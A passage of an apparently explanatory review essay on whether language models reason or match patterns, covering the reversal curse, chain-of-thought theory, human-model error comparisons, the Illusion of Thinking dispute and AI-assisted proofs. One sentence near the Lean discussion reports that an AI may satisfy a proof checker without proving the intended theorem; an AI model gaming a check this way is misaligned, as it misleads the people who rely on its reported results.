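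The second finding is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often cannot answer "Who is Bob's wife?" Coverage predicts this because the training data supports no swap that turns "Who is Alice's husband?" into "Who is Bob's wife?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task using proper inverses, such as "wife" for "husband", because "Alice is a doctor" does not imply that any given doctor is Alice. The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is slightly misleading because it omits this restriction.

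Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse by adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a model with 1 billion parameters went from getting almost no reversals right to getting 50% right. This challenges the idea that the curse is a fundamental limit of models that predict the next token, as many researchers thought.

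Ma and colleagues also proved that such statements can let a very simple model reverse facts. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it does not explain how a model learns that the two are inverses.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers a possible reason why the extra statements help. In models that learn by filling in hidden words, reversal worked only if training made the model predict "Alice" as well as "Bob". Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the model predict "Alice". But the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, so a model that answers both questions may not have learned how husbands and wives are related in general.

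The reversal curse is a problem with recalling facts from training. It is weak evidence about whether a model can reverse a statement in its prompt.

### From matching patterns to reasoning in steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that pattern matching and reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, though the debate usually treats them as alternatives. They also argue that next-token training can produce either. Which one it produces depends on how much of the earlier text a model needs to predict the next token.

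If a solution to 2x + 3 = 11 first includes the line 2x = 8, the next step depends only on that short equation. A model can learn that step from any problem that reaches 2x = 8. If the solution gives only the instructions "subtract 3, then divide by 2", the model has to work out the answer from the whole problem, so it is more likely to rely on resemblance to complete problems it has seen.

Nadgir and colleagues represent the first case with a de Bruijn graph. Each point is a string of c tokens, and each arrow leads to the string formed by dropping the first token and adding a new one at the end. A written solution is a path along the arrows. A model that has learned the arrows can combine them into paths it has never seen.

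This saves a great deal of training data because a graph can have far more paths than arrows. Imagine a journey with 11 stages and three towns at each stage, where every town has a road to all three towns at the next stage. There are only 90 roads but 177,147 routes. If E is the number of arrows, Nadgir and colleagues proved that

the expected number of random examples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all paths is at most E/ε.

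A path counts as covered when each of its arrows appears in at least one example. Covering 95% of the routes in the imaginary journey takes at most 90/0.05, or 1,800, examples. In experiments on larger graphs, small models learned more than 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations, using three kinds of written solution:

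| What the model wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97.3% |
| The operations only | 58.7% |
| The answer only | 56.4% |

Listing the operations was barely better than writing no steps at all. The operations-only model also seemed to make little use of what it wrote, since 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. This made it less affected when Nadgir and colleagues replaced about 30% of the operations with random ones. It still solved 428 problems, while the model that wrote out each equation solved only 190. The equation-writing model relied on its written steps, so an error in one equation often carried over into the next.

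Longer text does not explain the benefit. In another experiment, models answered questions about what characters in a story believed. A model that recorded each character's beliefs after every event scored 86.6%, compared with 43.8% for one that retold the story at similar length.

On this account, a model can match a familiar pattern at every step and still solve a problem unlike any it has seen. Chang and colleagues' chain-of-thought results also suggest this, since models needed much less data when they wrote down the intermediate values. Evidence that a model matches patterns therefore does not show that it cannot reason. When it fails, its written steps may have left out something that a later step needed.

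Nadgir and colleagues also looked for this structure in models they had not trained. They restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to reading only the prompt and the most recent part of their own chain of thought. With about a tenth of the chain visible, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on a harder mathematics test. When Qwen3-14B could instead read a similarly small random selection of its earlier tokens, it kept almost none of its accuracy on either test.

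The recent text evidently contains most of what these models need to continue. But someone reciting a poem from memory also needs only the last few words, so this experiment cannot distinguish reasoning from recitation. In the experiments with artificial graphs, the models completed paths that were not in their training data, which is better evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

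## What else could explain the failures?

Pattern matching is only one possible explanation for the errors described so far. People may make many of the same errors, in which case the errors do not set models apart. Models may work with symbols, but only approximately. Their design may limit how much they can compute before they write anything. Some of the tests may be faulty.

### People make similar errors

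Critics who call LLMs pattern matchers usually assume that people reason in some better way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption with questions about everyday causes and effects. They gave 142 people and 46 LLMs short scenarios, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. People and models often answered that the painting was now "South" of Ali, although it is still north.

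People were right 71% of the time, and they struggled with many of the same problems as the models. Across 22 groups of problems (eleven categories, each in two formats), people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B favoured the right answers. Irrelevant details affected both. When coffee was on a table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Carelessness doesn't fully explain such errors, because people who saw a problem twice often made the same mistake again and wrote a justification for it.

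Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of the similarity between human and model errors. They found some attention heads that responded mainly to content, such as a change from "painting" to "mountain", and others that responded mainly to the relation, such as a change from "north of" to "south of". Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' pattern of errors much less human. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning, though people can also step back and notice their mistakes.

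The design of the attention-head experiment favours that conclusion. It measured how closely models resembled people by whether both found the same problems hard, and much of the variation between problems was in their content. A head that processes problems about paintings and mountains in the same way cannot make one harder than the other, however much it contributes to the reasoning. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt all later processing.

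Some answers counted as errors may not be wrong. Someone who reads that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The answer key also contains mistakes. In one problem, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who then walks east or west and ends up north-east of the city. He must have walked east, which is what Gemma 3 27B and 73% of people answered, but the key gives "West". The study counted this correct answer as an error that people and models shared. In another problem, Mark faces south and turns 90 degrees to his right. He is then facing west, but the key gives east.

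The results also conflict with part of the proposed explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely think in compass directions. People did score lower on compass problems about nearby objects (58%) than about distant ones (64%). But if the explanation were right, they should have done better with nearby objects than with distant ones when the problem used "in front of" or "behind". Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that people did, but their results show the opposite, with 67% for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones.

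The best models were more accurate than people and avoided many of the errors that people make. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect these models' internals, so they don't know whether the models reason more abstractly or just match patterns better.

People don't share all of the models' errors. They coped well with the altered riddles and odd negated sentences that misled many models. The comparison with people best explains errors in everyday scenarios and belief bias, but it does little to explain why a model ignores a "not".

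### Symbols built from patterns

Even if people match patterns too, they still learn algebra and formal logic. A researcher's blog post, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, argues that people are not born able to manipulate symbols but learn to with effort, and that neural networks can learn an approximation in a similar way. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the best evidence for symbols in the human mind was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Neural networks now have similar abilities, so this evidence no longer distinguishes human minds from neural networks.

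Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compares LLMs' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but forms a picture from further away (Newsroom America, *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans*, 2026). On this view, a model could match patterns at a small scale and manipulate symbols at a larger one.

To look for symbols inside a network, researchers need to know what they would look like as lists of numbers. Suppose a network represents "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3). If it represented a sentence by adding up its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same, because both sums contain (3, 4). A tensor product representation avoids this by combining each word, or filler, with its position in the sentence, or role:

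representation = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler f by every number in the role r, which produces a grid. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the subject fills the first column of the grid and the object fills the second. The two sentences (leaving out the verb) then have different grids:

| | Subject column | Object column |
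|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Dogs chase cats | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

A real network may stretch and rotate the grid until nobody can see the columns, but the structure is still there.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a simple formula of this kind to imitate the internal representations of neural networks, including seven LLMs. When they replaced the real representations with the formula's output, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. Their most detailed study covered gpt-oss 20B on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When they edited a representation to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

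The formula also worked for combinations that were missing from its training sentences. When none of those sentences had "scientist" as the subject, it still correctly represented sentences that did. This suggests that the networks combine words with positions systematically instead of storing every pair as a separate pattern.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found similar structure in sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Their formula accounted for over 60% of the variation in three LLMs' activations. They also used it to calculate how the activations should change when one subject replaces another. Making that change had almost exactly the same effect on the models' answers as copying in the real activations.

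These sentences all followed one template, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles in advance. They tested whether the structure exists, but not whether it is built from smaller patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Zhang and McCoy's paper for the idea that many content-sensitive parts could together produce abstract behaviour, but its experiments do not test that.

Representing a statement correctly is also only part of reasoning. A model may keep P and Q in the right places in "if P then Q" and still wrongly infer P from Q. The negation studies come closer to locating a logical step inside a model. Yoon and colleagues, for example, traced part of the effect of "not" to particular attention heads and neurons. The relation-sensitive heads in Studdiford and Lupyan's study may also perform such a step, since they respond to "north of" whatever the object is. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic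 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings from inside models make it increasingly hard to claim that LLMs merely imitate language, if a theory of understanding connects those findings.

Approximate symbols could explain why a model reasons correctly about one subject but fails on another that requires the same logic. The approximation might be good for common combinations and poor for rare ones. Researchers could test this by checking whether models make more errors on problems where the formula fits their activations badly.

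### What a model can compute in one pass

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. To describe this limit exactly, theorists compare models with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if most of them are. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the number of gates in sequence stays fixed as the input grows and the total number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

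*Let Me Think!* (2025) states the theorem, which follows from work by Chiang. For any transformer (the type of network behind most LLMs) with a fixed number of layers, TC⁰ circuits can reproduce the output of a single pass almost exactly. The error can be as small as 2^(−p(n)), where n is the input length and p is any polynomial.

It follows that if a problem is outside TC⁰, no transformer can solve it in one pass for inputs of every length. Theorists believe that deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links is such a problem. Following a chain of "if X then Y" rules is the same kind of problem, with each rule as a link. However, the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it does not show that a particular model is too small for a chain of 128 rules.

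A chain of thought changes the result because it lets the model make many passes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length. These are the problems, such as finding routes, that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can do anything a computer can. In the proofs, the transformer writes down the state of the computation after each step, much as a person keeps track of a long sum on paper.

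The chain has to be long enough, though. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer is still confined to TC⁰. If a model chooses from V tokens at each of c log n steps, the number of possible chains is

V^(c log n) = n^(c log V),

which is just a power of n. A circuit can therefore check every possible chain at the same time and pick the one the model would have written. The same paper proves that making the layers wider doesn't escape the limit either. For some purposes a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), it lets a transformer keep track of a situation that changes repeatedly, such as which cup hides a ball. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves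 that even a small increase in how fast the number of steps grows lets transformers solve additional problems.

Older experiments fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a model with 6 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. It also reports that the success rate of Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, fell by a half to two-thirds with each operation added to a chain.

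The theory is less useful for explaining errors on short problems. Models answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", which does not require a long computation. The theorems about chains of thought also show only that suitable transformers exist, not that training produces them. A shortage of written steps may explain some failures on the deepest PROLONG problems, but most of the models already failed on much shorter programs.

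### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The best-known dispute over whether a test was at fault began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

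On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way for the other models and puzzles. Near that point, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to harder problems.

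Shojaee and colleagues also suggested a role for pattern matching. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves. The researchers think examples of River Crossing may be rarer on the web than examples of the Tower of Hanoi.

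In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that the models either ran out of space for long lists of moves or stopped the lists early. When he asked several models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct.

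The point about River Crossing is right, but the other two are weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and that he ran few trials. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without being able to carry out its steps.

Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote only that the "puzzle dynamics shift" at six pairs and did not say that those puzzles have no solution. The main result still held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs. Giving models the solution method did not help on a second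 puzzle either.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in short stages, so that reply length was no longer a problem, but the model still failed at around eight disks. The River Crossing results show that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. The model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but a simple routine solves these: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine is available.

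The Tower of Hanoi results have another possible explanation, which is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are. Its chance of finishing without an error would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The result looks like a sudden collapse, but the model is no worse at any single move. Asking for the moves in stages would not prevent it, because every stage still has to be right. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. However, a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

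*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with disks labelled in random order, so that a memorized list of moves wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, as would be expected if errors accumulate. But the error rate per move is probably not constant. Claude made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If the rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same point in both cases.

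*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that the errors are avoidable. A system that combined many LLM calls solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. So LLMs can make the individual moves, but not reliably enough to complete a single long attempt. PROLONG suggested the same about deduction.

### What each explanation predicts

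The explanations differ in what they predict when researchers change the problem or the model:

| Explanation | Rewording that keeps the logic | Larger models | Longer reasoning | Likeness to human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Harm if the new version resembles a problem with a different answer | Help if they learn more patterns, harm if they memorize misleading ones | Helps if each step is familiar | Only where people know the same patterns |
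| People do it too | The same changes mislead people | No clear prediction | Helps both, if it leads them to check their answers | High |
| Approximate symbols | Little effect, except with rare combinations | Better approximation, so fewer errors | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Limit of a single pass | No effect unless it adds steps | More layers help a little, wider layers do not remove the limit | Large benefit on problems with many steps | Low |
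| Accumulating errors | No effect unless it adds steps | Fewer errors per step, so a later collapse | More steps add risk, checking reduces it | Low |
| Faulty test | Matters if it creates or removes a fault | Better models may lose more marks | May lower scores | Careful people give the same "wrong" answers |

Some of the clearest evidence comes from rewording. The altered riddles misled models, as pattern matching predicts, but not people. The coffee and stew examples misled both. Each prediction about human errors is therefore right for some tasks and wrong for others.

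In Nadgir and colleagues' experiment, written reasoning steps made a large difference only when they included the resulting equations, which fits the single-pass theory. Larger Gemma 3 models handled "not" better, but a larger medical model handled it worse. Both results are consistent with pattern matching, which makes them harder to use as evidence.

Most of these explanations can be true of the same model. Pattern matching is about how a model chooses each step, the theorem is about how much it can do before writing a step down, and accumulating errors are about what happens over many steps. Approximate symbols are also compatible with pattern matching. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as swapping parts that behaved alike in training, and a model that can swap any animal into the subject of a sentence already has something like a symbol for "subject". The finding that people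 match patterns is compatible with the other explanations because it is a claim about people as well as models. A faulty test conflicts with them, because if the model's answer was correct, there was no failure to explain.

Giving a familiar symbol a new meaning while keeping the number of steps the same can help distinguish pattern matching from accumulating errors. Thimmaiah and colleagues came close to this when they tested models on programs with "+" and "−" swapped. QwQ 32B failed almost completely after the swap but not with unfamiliar symbols, so accumulating errors can't be the main cause of that failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swap but made many errors on much longer programs, even with ordinary symbols. The main cause of failure can therefore differ between models.

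## Why do models that prove theorems still fail simple tests?

Any explanation of the failures must also account for the successes. In 2026, AI systems disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, produced a computer-checked proof in quantum physics and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. John Pavlus's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes "intellectual whiplash" at the conflicting evidence. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles, but soon afterwards such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

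### A counterexample in geometry

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more by rescaling the grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so on a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. Larger numbers can give more neighbours, but they also need larger grids. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ).

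In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain. Their version runs roughly as follows:

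1. The number 65 works because its prime factors split further in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are two different steps of length √65.
2. In the Gaussian integers, getting many more choices means using more primes or higher powers, which makes the grid larger. The new proof uses a series of ever larger number systems instead. In a system of size f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors. If each pair allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations.
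3. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number. The combinations fall into h classes, and comparing two from the same class does give a number, one that represents a step of length 1. Some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f / h combinations, so there are at least that many steps.
4. This helps only if h grows slowly enough. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless series of number systems in which h is at most r^(2f), for a fixed r. The number of steps is then at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f, and k can be as large as necessary.
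5. The construction produces at most A^f points and roughly B^f pairs, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. A large enough k makes B greater than A. The number of pairs is then at least about the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is greater than 1.

The points start in a space with many dimensions, but the steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so their length is still 1 when the points are projected onto a plane. In this version the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin has raised that excess to 0.014.

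The model had to form an unpopular hypothesis, since most experts probably believed the conjecture. It wrote in its chain of thought that the best arrangements might involve extremely complicated algebraic numbers, that this was a possible source of counterexamples, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is close to what Peirce meant by abduction. The model then had to carry out a long deduction that kept two quantities in balance. Its proof used t primes with two choices each, so the gain grew like 2^t, while the loss grew like e^(cℓ log ℓ), where ℓ is the number of primes used to build the number systems and c is a constant. The model showed that t could grow as fast as ℓ², which outpaces ℓ log ℓ. Alon and colleagues call this part unnecessarily subtle, because a known result allows t to be arbitrarily large.

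The proof used known tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". This is consistent with Nadgir and colleagues' account, in which a model combines familiar steps into a path it has never seen. The proof is much harder to explain by resemblance to a whole problem seen in training, because nobody had used these tools to answer this question.

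### Two computer-checked proofs

The second result concerns pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI submitted a formal proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and reported that it passed their tests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). A computer had already verified the proof, so the committee mainly checked whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and the committee had to write stronger tests. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

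The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had accepted the proof and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed all the checks, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

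Small errors add up over 17 million lines, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Even at one error per million lines, the chance of a flawless result would be about 1 in 24 million if nothing corrected the errors. A correct proof of this length therefore requires a process that finds and fixes mistakes.

### Weaker models and shorter answers

Which models failed, and under what conditions, explains part of the puzzle. The table covers the main failure studies described so far and *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), which examines how errors develop in written reasoning.

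| Study | Task | Strongest or best-known models tested | Could the models reason at length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Completing phrases with "not" | Six models of about 7 billion parameters | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | Questions with "not" | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Not stated |
| Hasan and colleagues | "Incorrect" and "not correct" | Claude Opus 4.7 | Turned off where possible |
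| Fascendini and colleagues | Altered riddles | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Salimi and colleagues | Explanations from gradual evidence | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Off or at the minimum |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hidden rules in a text adventure | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash | Very little (512 tokens per reply) |
| Islam and colleagues | Contradictions in chains of rules | gpt-oss 20B and other small open models | Nine of the sixteen could |
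| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Guessing a hidden category | GPT-5.2-Chat | The reasoning models could |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | Programs with swapped symbols | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini | The reasoning models could |
| Al-Negheimish and colleagues | Deep proofs | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes (64,000 tokens for most) |
| Yang and Wang | Impossible engineering problems | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
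| Thoria and colleagues | Mathematics, science and programming | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | Yes |

In five of the twelve studies, the models had little or no room to reason, and a sixth does not report how much they had. All three studies of negation are among these six. Only Yang and Wang tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and both models rejected every flawed problem in the main test. No study tested the internal model that disproved Erdős's conjecture.

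The same model can perform very differently depending on the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro got some of the altered riddles wrong when it had to reply in a sentence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran the same model on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds, without internet access, and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. Its designers ran it after OpenAI announced its result, so they knew a counterexample existed, which may have influenced how they set up the problem.

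Weak models and short answers don't explain all of the failures, though. GPT-5.5 had plenty of room to reason in PROLONG but got many of the deepest proofs wrong, and three recent Claude models sometimes missed the flaws in Yang and Wang's textbook problems.

### Answers that can be checked

Mathematics also differs from most of the simple tests in how people use the answers. A developer can reward a model during training whenever a program accepts its proof, and can later discard the proofs that fail. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

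1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts can look excellent when paired with a reliable checker, because nobody needs to read the hundreds of failures. The same model scores 1% on a benchmark that gives it one attempt per question. Benchmarks also report the average over all their questions, whereas OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success.

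Formal checking can catch simple errors in a model's proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. A wrong sign in mathematics is like a missed "not" in a sentence. Three known retractions among roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, but others may contain errors that nobody has found yet. Lean code does not guarantee a correct result either. Xena recommends several tests before trusting AI-written code, partly because an AI may satisfy a checker without proving the intended theorem.

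Checking explains why the published proofs are reliable, but not how a model could write them. A model can guess "True" and be right half the time, but no realistic number of guesses would produce the unit distance proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used another AI system to improve the presentation. They don't say how many other attempts failed. Even if most did, one success is strong evidence that the model can produce such a proof, though not reliably.

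### Errors that survive long reasoning

Thoria and colleagues tried to find out when a chain of thought goes wrong. They prompted models to reason step by step and measured how uncertain each model was about every token it wrote. One measure was the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, which is small when the model is uncertain. They then trained a simple classifier to use these measures to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The classifier used measures from either the whole chain or only its opening, which ranged in length from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

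If a failure builds up throughout the reasoning, the whole chain should predict it best. If the model settles on a wrong approach early, the beginning may predict it better, because the later text adds only noise. Thoria and colleagues compared 23 combinations of model and test, some of them split by difficulty. The beginning predicted failure better in 14, a pattern they call "committed failure", and the whole chain did in nine, which they call "persistent uncertainty". Early commitment was clearest in Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, and persistent uncertainty was clearest in Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics.

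The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is weaker than the paper suggests. Most of the 14 early cases had an advantage small enough to be due to chance, and the average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also presents the beginning doing better in all 14 as a significant result, but this was guaranteed because a case counted as committed only if the beginning did better. The method shows when uncertainty best predicts an error, which may not be when the error occurs.

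The distinction would still be useful if it held up, because it affects whether repeating a question helps. A common safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times and take the majority answer. If the model makes the same early mistake each time, the answers will agree and the majority answer will be wrong. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 answers per question from three models. Disagreement between the answers predicted errors well for all three (about 0.78 on the same scale, compared with 0.42 for the uncertainty measures), including the one they had classed as committed. So that model's errors were not just the same mistake repeated 15 times, though its commitment was the weak kind.

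None of these results concerns negation or contradiction. Thoria and colleagues also tried logic questions from a law school admissions test but left them out of the main analysis because the models' failure rates didn't suit the method.

### A model that can't solve the easiest puzzle

Researchers call ability "jagged" when it is strong on some tasks and weak on closely related ones. Aatish Bhatia's *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026) shows how this can arise in a model small enough to understand. The task is the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

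Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sequence of tokens. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token gives the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a fixed algorithm and trained a GPT model from scratch to predict the next token. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. It could not have memorized the answers, because it had trained on about one in ten million of the more than ten trillion possible boards.

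Next, Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training boards probably included none. Yet every training solution passed through nearly solved boards at the end, so the model had seen the final move a million times. It had seen that move only at the end of a long game, when the position followed from the earlier moves, and never straight after a starting board. The model learned something that worked almost perfectly for the sentences it was trained on, but it did not learn the general rule "look at the board and move towards the solution".

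Something similar may happen in LLMs. Textbooks and papers contain many proofs, but hardly anyone writes "What is not the capital of Spain?" or describes a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday as if it were a riddle. Like the nearly solved board, these questions are easy for people but rare in the training data. The comparison is limited because Bhatia's model learned one task purely by imitation, while an LLM trains on many tasks, often with reinforcement learning as well. The 15-puzzle shows that a model can excel at hard problems and fail easy ones because the easy ones are rare in its training data, but it doesn't show that any particular LLM fails for this reason.

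### Will the failures pass?

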